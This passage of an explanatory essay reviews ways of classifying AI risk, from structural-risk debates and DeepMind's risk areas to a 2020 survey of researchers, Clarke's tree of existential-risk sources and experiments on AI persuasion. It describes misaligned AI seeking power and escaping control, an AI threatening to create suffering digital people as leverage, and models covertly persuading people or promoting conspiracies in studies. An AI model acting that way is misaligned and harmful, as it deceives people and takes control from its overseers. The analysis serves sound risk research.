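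The two concerns are compatible. A structural cause, as Clarke and Whittlestone define it, makes a harmful choice more likely without necessarily making it unavoidable or excusable. A regulator can fine a company for negligence and also change the rules for the whole industry. Shah's warning is mainly about how listeners will interpret the word "structural", and both sides offered only examples and personal impressions of how people use it.

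### Intended and unintended behaviour

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep one part of the distinction. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work, kills everyone, the people who switched it on may or may not have wanted that outcome. Byrnes found that newcomers tend to assume the danger is people who want that outcome, because an AI that acts against its makers' wishes sounds like science fiction. Some listeners still assumed this after many attempts to correct them, so he needed words for the difference.

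Rob Bensinger, who joined the discussion, also thought the distinction was natural. He argued that the case of a would-be dictator whose AI escapes control counts as unintended, because the dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. Krueger asked whether "intended" covered harms that people foresee but do not seek, and insisted that a known side effect is not an accident.

Byrnes then offered a case that is neither accident nor misuse. Two countries at war each tell their AGI to win, and the fighting wipes out humanity. The systems did roughly what the generals wanted, so there was no accident in Byrnes's sense, and neither side had to be a bad actor. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy for existential risk. Krueger thought the war also weakened the distinction between intended and unintended behaviour, since it would be odd to say that the designers had intended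 extinction. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions, and considered it clearly unintended behaviour when an AGI seizes power and kills everyone.

Byrnes's distinction is useful for deciding whether a technical fix would help, because alignment research can address an AI system that disobeys its designers but would not by itself stop the war. Krueger was more concerned with why people build and deploy dangerous systems. A single disaster could involve unintended behaviour by the AI, recklessness by its developer and a race between companies, so one can accept Byrnes's distinction and still take the structural perspective. Another commenter on Krueger's post concluded that, for reducing structural risk, working out which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them matters more than finding new ways to get AI to do impressive things.

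### Clarke's second thoughts

In a reply under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke largely agreed with Krueger's comment about the Uber crash. Clarke said that "well-described" had been unclear and that it would have been better to call the crash partly an accident.

Clarke then wrote more generally that the terminology now seemed mostly to introduce "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". For Clarke, the important point was that malice, incompetence and incentives can all make things go wrong, often in a complicated mixture, and that people thinking about AI risk should take this into account. They could still name each risk after the cause mostly responsible for it, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

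This view mostly drops the category that the original post had allowed, but it keeps the advice to look for incentives behind every risk. It also removes the temptation to think that labeling a risk fully explains it.

### Structural risk as a category

Other writers have continued to use the category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. The lead author is the same Rohin Shah, and Allan Dafoe is a co-author. The paper lists four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions; mistakes, in which it causes harm without knowing; and structural risks.

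They define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that could not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. This turns Zwetsloot and Dafoe's opening assumption about single agents into a condition a risk must meet to count as structural. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

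Shah and colleagues group risks into the four areas by the kind of remedy each needs. They say the areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and leave gaps. Structural risks often need solutions specific to each risk, including new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to provide, so the paper leaves these risks out of its scope. Shah and colleagues still expect technical work to help somewhat. For example, if developers can train models to meet many different targets, governments could regulate models using standards that are hard to state precisely.

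This is a sensible limit for a technical paper, but incentives also matter in the areas the paper does cover. The authors warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. In discussing mistakes, they add that it could lead armed forces to deploy AI where an error would be disastrous. Their examples of structural risk include AI companions that displace human relationships, dictatorships stabilised by surveillance, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious. The last does not obviously arise from interactions among several agents. An overview figure describes structural risks as cases "where no single agent is at fault", an implication Shah had noticed in the word two years earlier.

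The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls its third group of risks "systemic" rather than "structural". Scott Emmons, who also commented on Krueger's post and later contributed to the DeepMind paper, had noted in 2023 that "systemic" was the usual word in related work on system safety. Bengio and colleagues put loss of control under malfunctions, separate from systemic risks, even though competition could contribute to both. They also limited the 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI, whereas the previous year's edition had also covered privacy, one of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples of structural risk.

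*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a category of "multi-agent risks". This category covers interactions that go wrong because of incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, or because of how a system of many agents is organised. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk. Another suspected that they could be a key mechanism behind a different risk on the study's list, as people lose track of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody foresaw.

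## August 2022: a tree of the sources of existential risk

Before Clarke classified the routes to an AI catastrophe, he asked other researchers which ones they thought likely. In August 2020, he, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. The three published a summary of the results in June 2021.

### What 75 researchers expected

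Respondents had to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

- Superintelligence: a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- Part 2 of Christiano's essay: many AI systems seek influence and eventually fail together
- Part 1 of Christiano's essay: AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and people permanently lose some influence over the future
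- War: developments in AI worsen a war between people, and the war causes the catastrophe
- Misuse: someone causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside such a war
- Other scenarios

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". (Medians need not add up to 100%.) The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, in which AI systems take control, a combined probability of 50%.

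Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Someone with no opinion would give each of the six options about 17%, but 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' confidence in their answers was fairly low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (an answer chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice).

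Scott Alexander described some of the unpublished results in the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Respondents working on policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while those working on technology worried slightly more about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Alexander had expected war and misuse to rank higher than other risks, since people could destroy themselves with AI before anyone built a superintelligence.

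Carlier, Clarke and Schuett advised readers to treat the results cautiously, partly because the options overlapped. For example, influence-seeking systems could take over during a war that AI had made worse, and respondents might reasonably have put that outcome under either option.

Readers also disputed the definition of an AI catastrophe. The questionnaire counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that had nothing to do with AI, if a well-designed AGI would have prevented it. One of the three researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clearer, and guessed that few respondents had thought of them. Any respondents who did count them may have raised the figure for "other scenarios". Another reader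 objected that the definition combined the dangers of using AI too much and too little, which call for opposite remedies. The reply was that people could avoid both by making better decisions about AI, and that the questionnaire covered what might go wrong rather than remedies.

No 2025 or 2026 survey of researchers seems to have asked the same question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The average estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. But the threshold for catastrophic harm was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than an existential catastrophe.

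The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel made in May and June 2026. The median expert thought that if AI advances rapidly, there is a 10% chance it will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100. The published results on likely causes, however, cover much smaller events, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected those to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) measured how convincing AI experts found various accounts of the danger, not how they would divide the probability among them.

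The closest match is a survey of AI models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) had 241 language models choose the most likely primary cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from a list of four. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the answers, competitive pressure 10%, and malicious use almost none. These figures are not comparable with the researchers' 50%, because each model had to choose a single cause, even if it rated loss of control only slightly above competition. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including published surveys of experts.

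### The branches

Most of the "other scenarios" that respondents described in 2020 had no public write-up. Two years later, in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, Clarke set probabilities aside and tried to arrange all the main routes in one tree, including several that the questionnaire had not named:

- Misaligned power-seeking AI: capable AI systems seek power because it helps them pursue their goals, and humanity permanently loses its own power
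- AI worsens other sources of existential risk
  - Stable totalitarianism: a small group uses AI to control everyone else for a very long time
  - Value erosion: competition shapes the future so strongly that people become powerless, although they never explicitly lose control to AI
  - A "lame" future: people use AI to make certain values or institutions last, and the ones they choose are disappointing
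  - Dangerous technology: AI leads people to build and use something that causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse, such as an engineered pathogen
- AI worsens existential risk factors
  - Conflict: wars become more likely or more severe
  - Degraded epistemic processes: people become worse at producing information, judging claims and making decisions
- Extreme suffering from conflict between powerful AI systems

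Clarke classes the first three items under "other sources" as dystopias. Using terms from the philosopher Toby Ord, he describes a lame future as a dystopia that people want, stable totalitarianism as one that some people force on others, and value erosion as one that nobody wants.

A group could gain totalitarian power suddenly, by building AI systems much stronger than anyone else's. Clarke and Whittlestone, in their survey of AI's long-term effects, also describe a gradual route, in which machines would do nearly all the work, most people could no longer earn an income from their labour, and the few who owned the machines would control the future. Such a group could keep its power by using AI to find and suppress opponents. It could also build its aims into the AI systems that run society, since software, unlike a human successor, can pursue the same plan indefinitely.

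The branch on extreme suffering depends on digital people, which are computer simulations of people that might be as conscious as biological people. An AI system in a dispute with someone who cares about suffering could threaten to create large numbers of suffering digital people unless it got its way. It could make this threat in pursuit of some unrelated goal, without being cruel.

The tree has no branch for misuse or structural risk because Clarke sorts risks mainly by outcome, not by who or what is to blame. A dictator who uses AI for surveillance and a terrorist who uses it to design a pathogen both misuse it, but the outcomes differ and belong on separate branches. Structural causes can contribute to any branch, which fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structure as a perspective on risk. The sorting isn't entirely consistent, because misaligned AI is a cause and the dystopias differ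 partly in how they come about.

The tree is useful for checking whether a list of dangers has left something out, but less useful for choosing a remedy, because scenarios on the same branch may need very different ones. For example, Clarke puts engineered pathogens and nuclear war on the same branch. Careful screening of orders for synthetic DNA might stop an engineered pathogen, but it would do nothing about a nuclear war.

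### Competition against values

Value erosion is one of the less familiar branches. Clarke and Whittlestone support it by claiming that competition has so far shaped history more than deliberate choice has. A technology, institution or custom that gives its users an advantage will probably spread, even if it conflicts with what people value.

One of their examples is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The country largely eliminated firearms, and a social order dominated by the samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853, under threat of Western colonisation, Japan took up firearms again and adopted other Western customs and institutions, although this went against the values of its old elite.

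The same case shows that values can prevail for a long time when competition is weak. Japan managed without firearms until it faced rivals who could exploit their absence. A worldwide agreement to limit some use of AI would have no outside rivals, although members might still be tempted to cheat. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that AI systems better than people at making credible commitments might help rivals avoid arms races, leaving them more resources for things they value.

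Their main example of value erosion is more speculative. Suppose AI speeds up cognitive science so much that digital people become possible. Competition already leads people to give up family life or leisure for work, but biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to keep competing, and digital people might not. They could come under pressure to edit their preferences to become ever more productive, until little of what makes life worthwhile was left.

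In this example competition is no fiercer than before, but its worst possible result is much worse. In the tree, however, Clarke defines value erosion as AI increasing the influence of competition on the future. The two versions need different evidence. The example depends on whether digital people are possible and would compete in this way, but competition could gain influence without them, for instance if people lost their bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues later described.

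### Persuasion and trust

Clarke and Whittlestone begin their account of epistemic decline with the concern that social media's recommendation algorithms are worsening polarisation, and with the use of AI to mass-produce convincing false information. As AI advances, self-interested groups could also use tools that tailor arguments to each user to gain influence or spread harmful ideologies. If many groups did this, society might split into isolated communities that rarely exchanged ideas. Increasingly personalised news and entertainment could have the same effect without deliberate misuse. As people became aware of this, they might find it harder to trust any source of information.

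The danger would be greatest in a crisis that requires people to act together. Clarke and Whittlestone think a lack of trust in public health advice probably contributed to the hesitancy about vaccines and masks that made Covid-19 worse. They imagine a more virulent pandemic in which some groups spread false information for their own ends.

Later experiments confirm that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics and prepared in advance. In a separate test, AI was almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

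Personalisation seems to matter less than Clarke and Whittlestone's account would suggest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had larger effects than personalisation. They worked by getting the models to use more information, but they also made the models' claims less accurate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

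False information can be persuasive too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models told to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it, and models told to argue against it substantially reduced belief. Participants whose model promoted the theory trusted AI more afterwards than the other group did. Clarke and Whittlestone feared a general loss of trust, but this higher trust may be no better, because people who trust AI more after being misled have less reason to check what they hear. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the change in belief.

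In most of these experiments, participants had a conversation openly meant to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. Some of the 3,160 participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift produced by a single openly persuasive conversation. Since chatbots cannot force people into such conversations, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, although political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology.

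These findings weaken the case that persuasion tools will soon give self-interested groups great influence. They are weaker evidence about isolated communities or falling trust, which could develop over many years and affect people who never talk to a persuasive chatbot. An experiment that measures individual opinions about one policy for eight weeks is not designed to detect these changes.

### One war on two branches

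The hardest part of applying the tree is distinguishing sources of existential risk from risk factors. Suppose AI lets one country locate another's nuclear launchers, and the fear of losing them leads to war. If civilisation never recovers, the war belongs under dangerous technology. If civilisation recovers but countries no longer trust each other enough to deal with the next pandemic, it belongs under conflict.

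Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tracking creates a 4% chance of nuclear war, and that one such war in eight would cause an unrecoverable collapse. That adds 0.5 percentage points to the existential risk under dangerous technology. The other 3.5% is the chance of a war that adds to existential risk only by making later dangers worse. If such a war raised the chance of a later existential catastrophe from 10% to 14%, it would add 3.5% of four percentage points, or 0.14 points, to the conflict branch. An agreement that stopped the tracking would remove both amounts, so someone who looked at only one branch would underestimate its value.

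In a comment on *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a forum user called Mauricio proposed regrouping the middle of the tree. Mauricio thought other dangerous technology was clearly a risk factor and belonged with conflict and poor epistemics. Mauricio also suggested grouping the three dystopias under "long-term AI misuse", because "AI-enabled dystopia" could describe almost everything in the tree, and replacing "totalitarianism" with "authoritarianism", because "totalitarianism" often implies specific features such as a large political party.

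Clarke agreed with most of this, but said he had meant technology that was itself a source of existential risk. He said his examples should have been a pathogen that kills everyone and a nuclear war that leads to unrecoverable collapse. He added that "admittedly the boundary is fuzzy", and Mauricio accepted the point.

Mauricio's version would keep both outcomes of the nuclear war on one branch, making it easier to see everything a remedy would achieve. But it would list human extinction as a mere risk factor. "Misuse" is also a poor name for value erosion, where competition can cause the damage even if everyone uses AI as intended.

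### Other ways to divide the risks

Other writers have continued to propose classifications. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists schemes based on who is accountable, which kind of security is at stake, and whether an AI system becomes dangerous before or after deployment.

There is little sign that Clarke's tree influenced these. Two forum posts from June 2023 link to it, one of them a summary of work on AI governance. In February 2024, a reader mentioned it in a comment on a model by Stephen Clare, who had not referred to it.

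Clare had published the model on the blog Unfolding Atlas a few days earlier. In it, misalignment can arise during training, misuse after deployment, and systemic risks as AI spreads through society. Competition makes all three more likely, so Clare treats it as a risk factor. In the tree, competition has its own branch only in the form of value erosion. Clare uses that term more broadly than Clarke does, to include the misleading proxy goals from part 1 of Christiano's essay.

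In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks from AI by how the catastrophe develops over time. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event caused by superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as misinformation and political instability gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Clarke's risk factors could all contribute to an accumulative catastrophe. The tree lists them separately, whereas Kasirzadeh focuses on how they reinforce each other.

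*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all people, so it leaves out dystopias in which people survive. It classifies these events by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. In its example of unintended extinction, which Clarke might have called value erosion, robots take over the economy and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food.

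The nuclear war shows how differently the four schemes treat the same events:

| Classification | Sorts by | Where the nuclear war would go |
|---|---|---|
| *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* | What happens | Dangerous technology or conflict, depending on whether people recover |
| Unfolding Atlas | Stage of AI development | Probably the spread of AI through society, where Clare puts rapid military escalation |
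| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Development over time | Accumulative, if earlier harms left society too weak to recover |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Who intended to kill | Intentional killing by states, if almost everyone dies |

Critch and Tsimerman deal with overlaps by putting each scenario in the first category on their list that fits. Clarke could have used a similar rule for cases such as a totalitarian government that comes to power through war. The rule would not help with the nuclear war, because nobody could know at the start of the war whether civilisation would recover.
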